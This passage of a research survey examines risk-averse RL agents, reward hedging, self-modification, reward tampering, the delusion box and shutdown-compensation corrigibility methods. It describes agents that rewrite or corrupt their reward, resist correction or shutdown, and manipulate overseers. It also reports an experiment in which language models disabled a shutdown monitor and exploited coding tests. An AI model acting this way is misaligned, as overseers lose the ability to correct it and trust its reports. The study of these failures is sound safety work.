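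Even a reward in the safe form needs care in practice. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, while modern systems often revise their added rewards during training. When they do, it matters how they handle stored experience and whether they rescale rewards.

### How a hedge can slip in at the end

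The cancellation leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the episode ends. This term vanishes in an endless episode, but most training episodes end. Grześ gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns nothing and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the designer gives the first a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10 and the starting state a potential of zero, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ. It then chooses the wrong state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and designers nearly always use a much higher value.

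This leftover term also makes it possible to write a real hedge in what looks like the safe form. Suppose the careful worker's final state has a potential of −10 after success and 90 after failure, all other states have a potential of zero, and γ = 1. The added rewards then sum to exactly the perfect hedge from the previous section, and the worker stops taking care. Someone who checked only that the formula had the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would find nothing wrong.

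Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. This includes episodes that the program cuts off after a fixed number of steps, where almost any state can be the last. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the added reward on the final step, but that only moves the problem to the states just before the end. Setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee and removes the hedge.

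### Throwing reward away

So far the strange behaviour has come from an added reward, but it can also come from how the agent measures risk. A popular measure is the average return minus a multiple of the return's variance, which is the average squared distance from the average. It is a natural choice because, for returns that follow a bell curve, the certain equivalent of a CARA agent is exactly the average minus 1/(2ρ) times the variance. For other returns, the measure and the certain equivalent can differ widely.

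Suppose an agent maximises its average return minus 0.2 times the variance, and a coin toss will give it either 0 or 10. The average is 5 and the variance is 25, so the score is 5 − 0.2 × 25, or 0. If the agent throws away 5 whenever it wins, it ends up with 0 or 5. The average falls to 2.5, but the variance falls to 6.25, so the score rises to 1.25, the highest the agent can reach by throwing away winnings.

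*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes the same effect over several steps. A decision maker that has done unexpectedly well early may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small. To a principal, this would look like an agent that does better than expected and then sabotages its own work.

Throwing away the 5 is a kind of hedge that the agent makes for itself, but it only lowers the good outcome without raising the bad one. A balanced hedge that subtracted 5 after a win and added 5 after a loss would be better for everyone here. The agent would have 5 for certain and a score of 5, with no reason to waste anything.

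An agent with exponential utility never throws reward away, because its utility always rises with total reward. Giving up 5 in one outcome therefore lowers its average utility. With a risk tolerance of 2.5, which corresponds to the factor of 0.2, the original coin toss has a certainty equivalent of 1.69, compared with 1.42 for the version in which the agent gives up 5.

Economists have repaired the mean-variance measure with monotone mean-variance preferences, which score a gamble by the best ordinary mean-variance score the agent could reach by throwing some reward away. The original coin toss then scores 1.25 as it stands, so the agent gains nothing by actually discarding the 5.

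Limiting the variance instead of subtracting it also leads to odd behaviour. Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider an agent that wants the highest average reward but must keep the variance at or below 0.5. One action always yields 0, and the other yields a reward with an average of 1 and a variance of 1. Always taking the second action would break the limit. The agent can stay within the limit by taking that action at random a quarter of the time, so a rule meant to reduce uncertainty makes the agent's behaviour less predictable.

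They also prove that finding the best policy under a variance limit is NP-hard in some cases, so no known method solves all such problems quickly. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes optimising mean and variance over a fixed-length episode as lacking an efficient approach. A real agent with such an objective would probably follow an approximate policy, so a designer could not tell from the objective alone whether the agent would waste reward.

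### Plans the agent later abandons

Another common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen percentage of outcomes, counted from the worst. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains that choosing 100% gives the ordinary average, while smaller percentages put more weight on bad outcomes. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that designers use CVaR in safety-critical applications to prevent rare catastrophes.

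CVaR never improves when an agent discards reward, but it is time-inconsistent. The plan that is best at the start can be one the agent will reject when it is time to carry it out.

Suppose an agent maximises the average of the worst half of its outcomes. Half the time, the first stage of its task goes well and it gets a total of 10. Otherwise, it has to choose between a sure 6 and an even chance of 4 or 12. Before the first stage, its two plans compare as follows:

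| Plan if the first stage goes badly | Possible totals | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 6 | 10 (50%), 6 (50%) | 6 |
| Take the gamble | 12 (25%), 10 (50%), 4 (25%) | 7 |

The agent plans to gamble. The worst half of the plan's outcomes consists of 4s and an equal share of 10s, which average 7. Then the first stage goes badly, and the agent applies the same measure to the outcomes that remain. The worst half of the gamble is now just the 4, so the agent takes the sure 6 instead. Its plan already allowed for a bad first stage, and its attitude to risk is the same, but the 10s that made the gamble look acceptable are no longer possible.

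A principal who approved the first plan would see the agent depart from it for no obvious reason. The agent can become more cautious than planned, as it does here, or less cautious. The mean-variance agent that planned to throw away 5, for example, will keep the whole 10 once it has won, because there is then no variance left to reduce.

The usual remedy for CVaR is to let the agent remember something about its original plan, which Muni and colleagues describe as adding a continuous variable to the state. In the example, the agent could remember the number 10, the top of the worst half under the original plan, and then minimise how far it expects to fall short of 10. The sure 6 falls short by 4. The gamble falls short by 6 half the time and by nothing the other half, which averages 3, so the agent sticks to its plan and gambles. This technique is called state augmentation, but it is unrelated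 to reward augmentation because it gives the agent more to remember and no new reward.

An agent that maximises expected utility avoids time inconsistency, provided that it keeps track of what it has already earned. A CARA agent does not need this record, because its caution does not depend on how much it has. But it must still keep track of time if it discounts its rewards. After t steps, a reward counts for only γᵗ of its size, so an agent following its original plan acts with a risk tolerance of ρ/γᵗ. If γ is 0.99, this is about 2.7 times ρ after 100 steps. An agent that restarts its calculation at each step with the original ρ will therefore be more cautious than it planned to be.

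An agent that foresees its own change of mind may do worse than one that does not. Mannor and Tsitsiklis illustrate this with a two-step problem that they use to show the value of remembering past reward. The agent wants the highest average return it can get with zero variance. It can stop immediately with nothing, or accept a first reward of 0 or 1 at even odds and then choose whether to take a further 1. The best plan is to accept the first reward and take the further 1 only if the first was 0, which guarantees a total of 1.

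But once the agent has received the first 1, taking another involves no risk, and an agent that recalculates at that point will take it. Its total is then 1 or 2, which is never worse than the plan but has some variance. An agent that expects to do this must therefore stop with nothing. If it could bind its later choices, it could get a certain 1, so a time-inconsistent agent may have a motive to modify itself.

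## Theory of self-modification: when an agent would rewrite its own reward

An agent that can edit its own program could constrain its later choices. It could also give itself a hedge without buying one, by adding a line to its stored reward function. Whether it has a reason to make such an edit depends on which reward function it uses to judge the result and whether it foresees how the edit would change its later actions.

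### Three kinds of agent

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study an agent that chooses both an action and the function that will score its situation from then on, at every step. They call this a utility function, but it scores single steps, as a reward function does. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the agent adds them up with a discount factor γ. The model lets the agent make any change to itself at any time, which is more freedom than a real system is likely to have. If this agent leaves its reward alone, one less able to change itself should too.

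They compare three types of agent:

| | Function that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | Attitude to changing its reward | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will hold by then | Old or new | Seeks the change | Acts only to survive |
| Ignorant | The one it holds now | Old | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it holds now | New | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

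In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and its reward depends on making legal moves and winning. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its reward function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent types the command, because it scores each future step with whatever function it will hold at that step, and a constant score of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which no policy can beat. After that, its chess moves don't affect its score, and it has nothing left to do except stop anyone from restoring the old function. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop, though they also allow for a milder case in which it is indifferent to being shut down. They regard ordinary reinforcement learning as hedonistic because it maximises the reward that arrives at each step.

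An ignorant agent predicts its later actions as if nothing could change them. It assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it may pick either. The paper counts it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would not count the damage to its later decisions against driving into the rock.

A realistic agent foresees that if it rewrote its reward to give 1 for every move, it would play badly and win fewer games. Its present function scores that outcome low, so it doesn't make the change. In general, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original function, every policy it later switches to also acts optimally by that function. Suppose a new policy would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so switching to that policy would lower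 its expected score, and an optimal policy would not make the switch. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. Its value for safety is limited because they measure performance by the original function, which they admit makes the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent may modify itself so that it stops learning.

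The idea that capable agents protect their goals is usually traced to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Clark builds on it in *The Veto Variable* (2026), arguing that an agent can expect to achieve less of its goal if people have the power to revoke it. This assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. The effect has the same direction for risk-averse and risk-neutral agents, as long as achieving more of the goal always has more utility. The philosopher Gallow objects that randomly chosen desires produce only a bias towards such behaviour, though he does find a bias towards preserving one's own desires. Clark concedes that the size of these effects is unsettled.

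### How a diagram reveals a reason to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses influence diagrams to determine when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward function. In the usual diagram of a reinforcement learning task, arrows run from the agent's action to the next state of the world, and from there to the reward. The paper adds a node at each step for the stored reward function. An arrow must run from the action to this node because the function is normally a program on a computer, which the agent's actions may be able to change.

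The diagram now has two kinds of path from action to reward. One goes through the state of the world, which the user cares about, and the other goes only through the reward function. The test that flags a hedge on an event the agent can influence also flags the second kind of path, so the agent may be able to earn reward by tampering with the function, unless the function already gives the maximum in every state.

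Their example takes place on a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is:

reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

θ_diamond and θ_rock can each be +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_diamond should be +1 and θ_rock should be −1, but the program starts with the wrong values and rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both values. If the agent steps on one of two special tiles, it flips a value itself. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that plans optimally will set both values to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it then gets a reward of 2 per step, while the user's intended function would give 0.

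The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber, is current-reward optimisation. An ordinary agent at step k adds up future rewards as each future function would score them:

R(s_{k+1}; θ_{k+1}) + R(s_{k+2}; θ_{k+2}) + …

A current-reward agent scores the same states with the function it holds at step k:

R(s_{k+1}; θ_k) + R(s_{k+2}; θ_k) + …

A later change to θ no longer adds to this total directly, but it can still affect it, because the agent will act on the new function once it has it. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways of handling this. One agent takes the change in its later behaviour into account, much like the realistic agent of 2016. It avoids both the user and the special tiles so that it can keep gathering rocks. The other plans as if it would follow its present function forever, much like the ignorant agent. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the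 tiles, so it walks past the user, gets the correct function and gathers diamonds.

The same ignorance that exposed an agent to accidents in the 2016 paper therefore makes this agent correctable. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

Both results depend on which arrows are missing from the diagram. The reward function must be private, affecting the world only through the agent's actions. It must also score states of the world, not the reward function itself. For the agent that anticipates its later behaviour, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

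### The delusion box

An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still feed it false information. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program freely. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward through those sensors, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

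They also work out how sure the agent must be that it has such a box before it will use it. Let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and r the average reward it expects without using it. The expected reward from using the box is more than P. The expected reward from honest work is less than P × r + (1 − P), even assuming that it would earn the maximum if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly sooner. This upper limit is about 67% for an agent that averages 0.5 by honest work and 91% for one that averages 0.9.

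Agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs also use the box, because they judge success by what they observe. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the world from faked observations. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because it keeps getting the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. They present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems.

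Writers on AI often call such behaviour wireheading. They are comparing it to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats pressed a button that stimulated the brain's pleasure centre until they forgot to eat and sleep. Writers use the word loosely, sometimes for changes to the reward function and sometimes only for false inputs.

The difference between changing the reward function and corrupting its inputs matters because current-reward optimisation prevents only the first. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's design would still use the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations. Likewise, the realistic chess player won't change its reward function, but it might change the program that reports who won.

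Hibbard proposes defining the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that knows it has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera then gets no credit for a diamond. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with bad models will have much simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

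### Why an agent would rarely write its own hedge

None of these papers considers hedges. The argument that follows is an inference from their results, and they do not prove it.

The 2016 theorem concerns agents that maximise an average total, so it does not directly cover risk-averse ones. But its proof requires only that the agent maximise the average of the same quantity throughout. An expected-utility maximiser, such as a CARA agent, does this with the utility of its whole return, so the theorem should apply to it too.

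The careful worker from the section on decision theory earns 100 for success and nothing for failure. If it is realistic, it could still write the perfect hedge into its own reward function, subtracting 10 on success and adding 90 on failure, but it would judge that edit by its present function. The added and subtracted amounts would not count in that judgement, because they change only what a later function will return. The edit would, however, lead the worker to stop taking care, which would reduce the value under its present function from 74.1 to 47.7, a loss of 26.4. If the worker then failed on purpose, which the edited function rates as highly as careless work, the loss would be the whole 74.1. If the edit did not change the worker's later behaviour, the value would stay the same.

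Now suppose an outside party offers the same payments in a form that the worker's current reward function counts. The worker accepts, stops taking care and ends up with 90. A realistic agent therefore has no reason to rewrite its reward function as a hedge, but it will still accept hedges from outside parties, with all the problems of moral hazard.

An agent can hedge only with payments that its reward function counts. An insurance payout works if the reward function counts money, but the agent on the grid could only hedge with diamonds. A designer can therefore limit an agent's opportunities to hedge by choosing a reward that outsiders cannot easily supply.

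A hedonistic agent does value the edited numbers, but it has no reason to stop at a hedge. Suppose an agent with a risk tolerance of 100 gets either 100 or nothing on a coin toss. The gamble's certain equivalent is 38.0. The agent could write a balanced hedge into its reward function and get 50 whatever happens, but it could also write in the maximum for both outcomes and always get 100. More generally, if M is the largest total that the function can return, a certain M is at least as good as any gamble over the possible totals for any agent whose utility rises with reward.

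A hedge is balanced because someone has to sell it without losing money. An agent that edits its own reward needs no seller, so it can raise its reward in some outcomes without lowering it in others, and its hedging becomes reward tampering.

The exception is an agent that cannot raise its average reward without being caught. Suppose the overseers track the coin-toss agent's average recorded reward and investigate any increase. The balanced hedge keeps that average at 50 but raises the agent's certain equivalent from 38.0 to 50. A risk-neutral agent would gain nothing from this edit, so risk aversion gives an agent a reason to tamper in a way that a check on averages will miss. The overseers could still notice that the recorded reward no longer varies with the coin.

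A hedge in the world can also make tampering less attractive. Suppose the coin-toss agent can try to seize the full 100, but gets nothing if the attempt fails. Without a hedge, honest work is an even gamble between 100 and nothing, so the agent tampers whenever its chance of success is above 50%. With a fair hedge, honest work gives it a sure 50, so it tampers only if the chance is above about 62%. The hedge loses this deterrent effect if it also pays out after a failed attempt.

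An ignorant agent neither seeks nor avoids a stored hedge. If it acquires one by accident, or its designer adds one, it will act on the new function like any other agent.

### Agents that want to bind their later selves

A realistic agent leaves its reward unchanged because its later choices will already be the ones it now prefers. This reasoning fails for an agent with a time-inconsistent measure of risk, which may later make choices it would now reject.

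One example is the agent in the previous section that judged plans by the average of their worst half. It planned to gamble on 4 or 12 after a bad first stage but then took a sure 6, which lowered its score from 7 to 6. Suppose it can edit its reward function at the start, and adds a bonus of 3 for taking the gamble after a bad first stage. The gamble then appears to give 7 or 15. The gamble's worst half is now 7, which beats the sure 6, so the agent gambles. The edit raises the agent's score from 6 to 7 under the original reward function, which doesn't include the bonus.

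The edit is meant to make the later agent take a risk that it would otherwise refuse. Someone inspecting the code might well mistake it for a hedge, because it gives a reward only after things have gone badly. An agent that remembers its original plan, as the usual remedy for this measure requires, does not need this edit.

### Agents whose reward others can read

If other people or programs can read an agent's stored reward function and respond to it, changing the function affects the world through their responses. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention that an agent might then alter its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

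An agent might also rewrite its reward to drive a harder bargain. Suppose an agent and a trading partner can share 100 if they agree, and get nothing if they do not. The partner makes a single offer in whole numbers. If the agent's reward is its share, the partner offers 1 and the agent accepts. If the agent first adds a reward of 60 for failing to reach a deal, and lets the partner read its code, the partner has to offer 61. The agent gains 60 by its original reward function, and never collects the reward it added.

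This edit has the form of a hedge, since it rewards the agent when the deal falls through, and a realistic agent has a good reason to make it. It works only if the partner can check the code and believes that the agent won't change it back. If the partner misreads the code, the agent will reject a deal it would have accepted under its original function.

An agent could use the same method on its overseers. If they worry less about a system that loses nothing by being shut down, the agent has a reason to show them a reward function that compensates it for shutdown. This might be safe if the function controls the agent's later behaviour, but it would provide little protection if the agent kept another copy elsewhere.

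### Agents that misjudge a change

The 2016 paper assumes the agent knows what each change to itself will do. A real agent could be wrong about this in at least two ways that matter for hedging.

An agent might smooth its reward for another reason and miss the side effects. For example, rewards that vary a lot can slow learning, so an agent allowed to tune its own training might add a term that cancels some of the variation. If it checks the term assuming that its policy will stay the same, it will make the mistake described in the section on decision theory, and the careful worker will again stop taking care.

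An agent's reward function might measure a record instead of the thing recorded. Suppose a trading program's reward is the balance shown in an account file that it can edit. Under its present reward function, a false entry is worth as much as a real payment, so even a realistic agent may write one. It then has no more reason than a hedonistic agent to keep the entries balanced. Whether such an agent hedges honestly or tampers with the file depends mainly on how well the file is protected.

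### Whether trained systems fit any of these types

All these results describe ideal agents with a known objective. Researchers disagree about whether training by reward produces anything of the kind.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of its reward. They told readers of The Decoder that deploying such a reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their argument starts from an ambiguity that also appears in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). If an agent has always received the reward its operator gave, its reward could be whatever the operator gives or whatever number the computer has stored. The agent's experience fits both explanations equally well until the two values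 differ. An agent that is unsure has a reason to find out which is right, and if the stored number determines its reward, it has a reason to secure that number against everyone else.

The paper makes six assumptions. The first is that an advanced agent will be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how an unknown environment works, including where its reward comes from. The argument also assumes that the agent does not favour the innocent explanation from the start, and that it loses little by testing that explanation against the alternative. Cohen defended the assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Using figures that he says lean towards optimism, he gave a 10% chance that at least one assumption would fail for every dangerously advanced agent built by people who took no precautions against the problem. These figures are his own judgements,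 and nobody has measured the quantities behind them.

Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" disputes the assumption that an agent trained with reward will pursue reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and the resulting system need not pursue reward. A system rewarded for winning at chess may try to win at chess rather than to get reward. People are the main example, since most do not try to maximise the dopamine in their brains.

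Cohen accepts the chess case but thinks it does not generalise. To do well at a long series of unfamiliar video games, playing each 50 times, a system has to watch which actions bring reward, work out why, and then do what brings more. He calls this deliberately optimising reward, and argues that a system that has learned to do it in one setting would try it in others. He also rejects the comparison with people, because evolution gave them drives that they did not learn from reward.

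Cohen's reply about people is weaker than he suggests, because his critics' account does include inborn reward circuits and other forms of learning. The video game example is stronger, but it shows only that a capable system will study how reward arises. A player who watches the score to learn the rules of a new game would not usually count hacking the scoreboard as a win. Cohen would answer that he is predicting behaviour, and that a system that refines its idea of success by looking at reward will behave like one that seeks reward. That seems right as long as both aims lead to the same actions, but they could lead to different ones when the system can tamper with its reward.

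Training could also push a system from one type towards the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that a system that finds ways to exploit its reward and knows it is in training may develop a habit of reasoning about how to affect its feedback. This could happen even with a flawless reward function, because tampering earns high reward under any function. A system that never has a chance to tamper during training would not acquire the habit in this way.

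The choice of learning algorithm may also matter. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values each action as if the best available action will follow it, ignores later changes to its own behaviour. The analyses also suggest that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions that actually follow, take these changes into account. *How RL agents behave when their actions are modified* describes some standard agents as correctable because they ignore the possibility that someone will modify their actions. But it is unclear how far these findings apply to large language models, which learn much of their behaviour from text before any reward is involved.

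Turner's view does not make hedging less likely. A system that has learned to care about profit, task completion or approval can still be averse to risk in those things, and would then look for ways to hedge them. It would also have a reason to interfere with its reward process. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want to control the button that delivers its reward, if only to stop training from changing its values. To its overseers, it would then look like a hedonistic agent, even though reward was never its goal.

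## Theory of changing objectives: compensation and rewards learned on the job

An agent might stop resisting changes to its reward function if it lost nothing by them. Some researchers have therefore proposed compensating the agent, which hedges it against changes its designers make. Others let the agent start out unsure of its reward function and learn it from people as it works. Both designs have problems when the agent can influence the event that determines its objective.

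### Compensation for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines somebody holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A capable system would seize the detonator before doing anything else. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as success, seizing the detonator would be wasted effort. Armstrong's method, utility indifference, makes the system value the two equally by adding a correction to its utility function. The designers don't need to understand the rest of that function.

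*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to a shutdown button. It calls an agent corrigible if the agent cooperates with attempts to correct it or turn it off. The agent in the paper takes an action a, learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility function is the normal one, U_N, unless the button is pressed, in which case it is U_S, which rewards shutting down.

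The simplest correction is to give the agent a fixed reward, c, for shutting down. Suppose the agent receives 100 if nobody presses the button, the programmers press it 10% of the time, and disabling it reduces the agent's reward by 2. The agent's expected reward is 90 + 0.1c if it leaves the button alone and 98 if it disables it, so it disables the button if c is below 80. If c is above 100, the agent prefers shutdown and has a reason to provoke the programmers into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues prove that shutdown rewards that are too low or too high have these effects in general, and note that c must be more exact when the agent loses less by manipulation. A value of c that starts out right can also become wrong, for example if the agent wins a lottery and has more to lose from shutdown.

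They therefore recalculate the payment for each action:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

If somebody presses the button, the agent receives f(a) on top of U_S. The first term of f(a) is the utility the agent expects from action a if nobody presses the button, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same with or without a press, so it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. The correction doesn't interfere with the shutdown, because by then no choice can change f(a).

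This correction is a perfect hedge on the button, which the designer provides without the agent giving up anything in return. If the agent would earn 100 by continuing to run and nothing after shutdown, the correction adds 100 if the button is pressed and nothing if it isn't, so the agent is equally well off either way. Hedging an event that the agent can influence normally invites moral hazard, but here the payout depends on the agent's action, so the designer is like an insurer who can see how careful a customer is.

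Soares and colleagues express the correction in units of utility. If a designer gave it in units of reward instead, a risk-averse agent would respond differently. The coin-toss agent in the previous section values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 38.0. If shutdown gave it the average of 50, it would give up about 12 to make somebody press the button. The right amount is 38.0, so the designer has to know the agent's risk tolerance.

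### Shutdown on bad days only

Recalculating the compensation doesn't prevent every abuse. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it averages 5 when the button isn't pressed. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the average without a press rises to 10, and the agent gets 10 in compensation on tails. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely.

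The ice-cream seller would have a similar incentive if the van's owner sometimes kept the van off the road and paid her for those days at her average takings from the days she worked. She would want the owner to do this whenever it rained, because she would receive the average instead of a rainy day's low takings, and leaving out the rainy days would raise that average.

Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes. An agent that can't reach the shutdown button might commit to doing damage after bad news, so that the programmers press it. If the programmers tend to press the button after what the agent regards as very good news, the agent has a reason to change that tendency.

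Armstrong's original version ties the correction to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, which triggers the explosives with very high probability. The agent can't influence the measurement, so it can't arrange to be destroyed only when things are going badly for it. Armstrong also prefers a truly random event because, if the agent worked out the result in advance, the formula might require dividing by a probability of zero.

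### No stake in a safe shutdown

The agent with the recalculated compensation also has no reason to keep its shutdown working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a construction project. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so. Suppose that leaving out this feature raises the agent's utility by 1 in normal operation and makes a shutdown worse by 1,000. The term that cancels the value of shutdown changes by the same 1,000, so the agent doesn't bear the loss, and its utility is 1 higher whether or not somebody presses the button. This is moral hazard again, since the correction offsets the whole loss from a bad shutdown.

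Compensation also leads the agent to take bad bets. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show that an agent whose reward is constant whenever a coin lands heads behaves as if heads were impossible, and would bet on tails at any odds. They offer this as a way to make an agent disregard an event. But the agent in *Corrigibility* would likewise accept a bet in which it gains 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does, even if it knew that a press was almost certain. Soares and colleagues report that a later version of Armstrong's method no longer makes the agent neglect shutdown but still leads it to take bad gambles.

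Armstrong and O'Rourke extend compensation to an agent that switches from one reward function to another at a set time. They prove that it acts optimally by the old function before the switch and by the new one afterwards. They admit that the compensation isn't stable, because the agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it. They suggest making it more stable by cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new reward.

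### Later versions

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent a reward equal to what it would expect to receive once it has reached the state in which the button comes into play. The agent may still avoid that state. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) creates indifference by editing the agent's planning model. Deleting every reward from that model would work reliably but would leave the agent useless, so the designer needs a milder edit.

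*Absolutist AI* (2023) says that the balancing needed to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button is nearly impossible. It instead proposes an agent that prefers to keep running but has duties not to interfere with the button and to comply with it. It concedes that such an agent would look for loopholes in its duties. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues for agents that want shutdown, which is deliberate over-hedging. It addresses the objection that these agents would manipulate people into pressing the button, and argues that the problem is not so serious.

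Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a preprint revised in August 2026, changes the amount that the compensation is based on. The agent gets the power to refuse any update at no cost, and its reward for each action is:

expected return from the action if the agent refuses updates + a small bonus if it accepts them

The agent receives this reward before the action takes effect and ignores all later rewards, so an update can't reduce what it receives. In the coin example, the arm would no longer help, because an agent that ignored the button would still average only 5. The bonus is for willingness to accept updates, whether or not one arrives, so the agent has no reason to provoke one.

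Hudson tested this in a simulation where agents pick fruit and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update. Agents that got a large reward for each update often passed up ripe fruit beside them to go after supervised fruit, much as an over-hedged agent would. Agents with the transformed reward came slightly closer to the intended behaviour overall.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would have them shut down if it noticed. When asked to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, though they still exploited the tests in about 92% of cases. Hudson had in effect told them that accepting shutdown scored higher, so the result shows that models can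 follow such a goal, but not that training would instil it. The method also doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the agent.

### Learning the reward while acting

An agent that learns its reward from people has a reason to listen to them, but *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that it also has a reason to manipulate them into changes that make a high score easier to get.

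Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. At the door it judges age by looks, and it loses 1 if it asks for identification or if one of the rare human checks catches a mistake. The robot earns about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody and serves alcohol to teenagers.

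Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that a learning process should meet:

- It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change.
- It is unriggable if no policy can change the average of the reward functions that the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities.

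Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker reward gives 10 and the doctor reward gives 1. Whether the process meets the conditions depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

| What the child expects | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents give the same answer, banker or doctor at even odds | No | No |
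| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | No | Yes |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Yes | Yes |

If the child already knows that the parents will disagree, it learns nothing by asking. It chooses its reward by choosing whom to ask.

### Worse under every candidate reward

Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 under either reward function:

| | Banker reward | Doctor reward |
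|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But asking the mother gives the child the banker reward and a score of 9, while asking the father gives it the doctor reward and a score of 1. An agent that maximises whichever reward it ends up with will therefore ask the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They compared these agents with others that always used the reward function the mother would name, which the researchers treated as correct. When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent asked neither. Until it asked, it scored itself on an even mix of the banker and doctor rewards, so it went straight to the banker's money and gave itself 4.9. Under the correct reward function it earned −0.1, while the comparison agent earned 0.9.

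An unriggable process did better but still led to a poor choice. When each parent's answer was a separate coin toss, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It scored itself at 5.2 on average but earned only 2.45 by the correct reward function, compared with 5.0 for the agent that walked to the mother.

### How the two conditions are related

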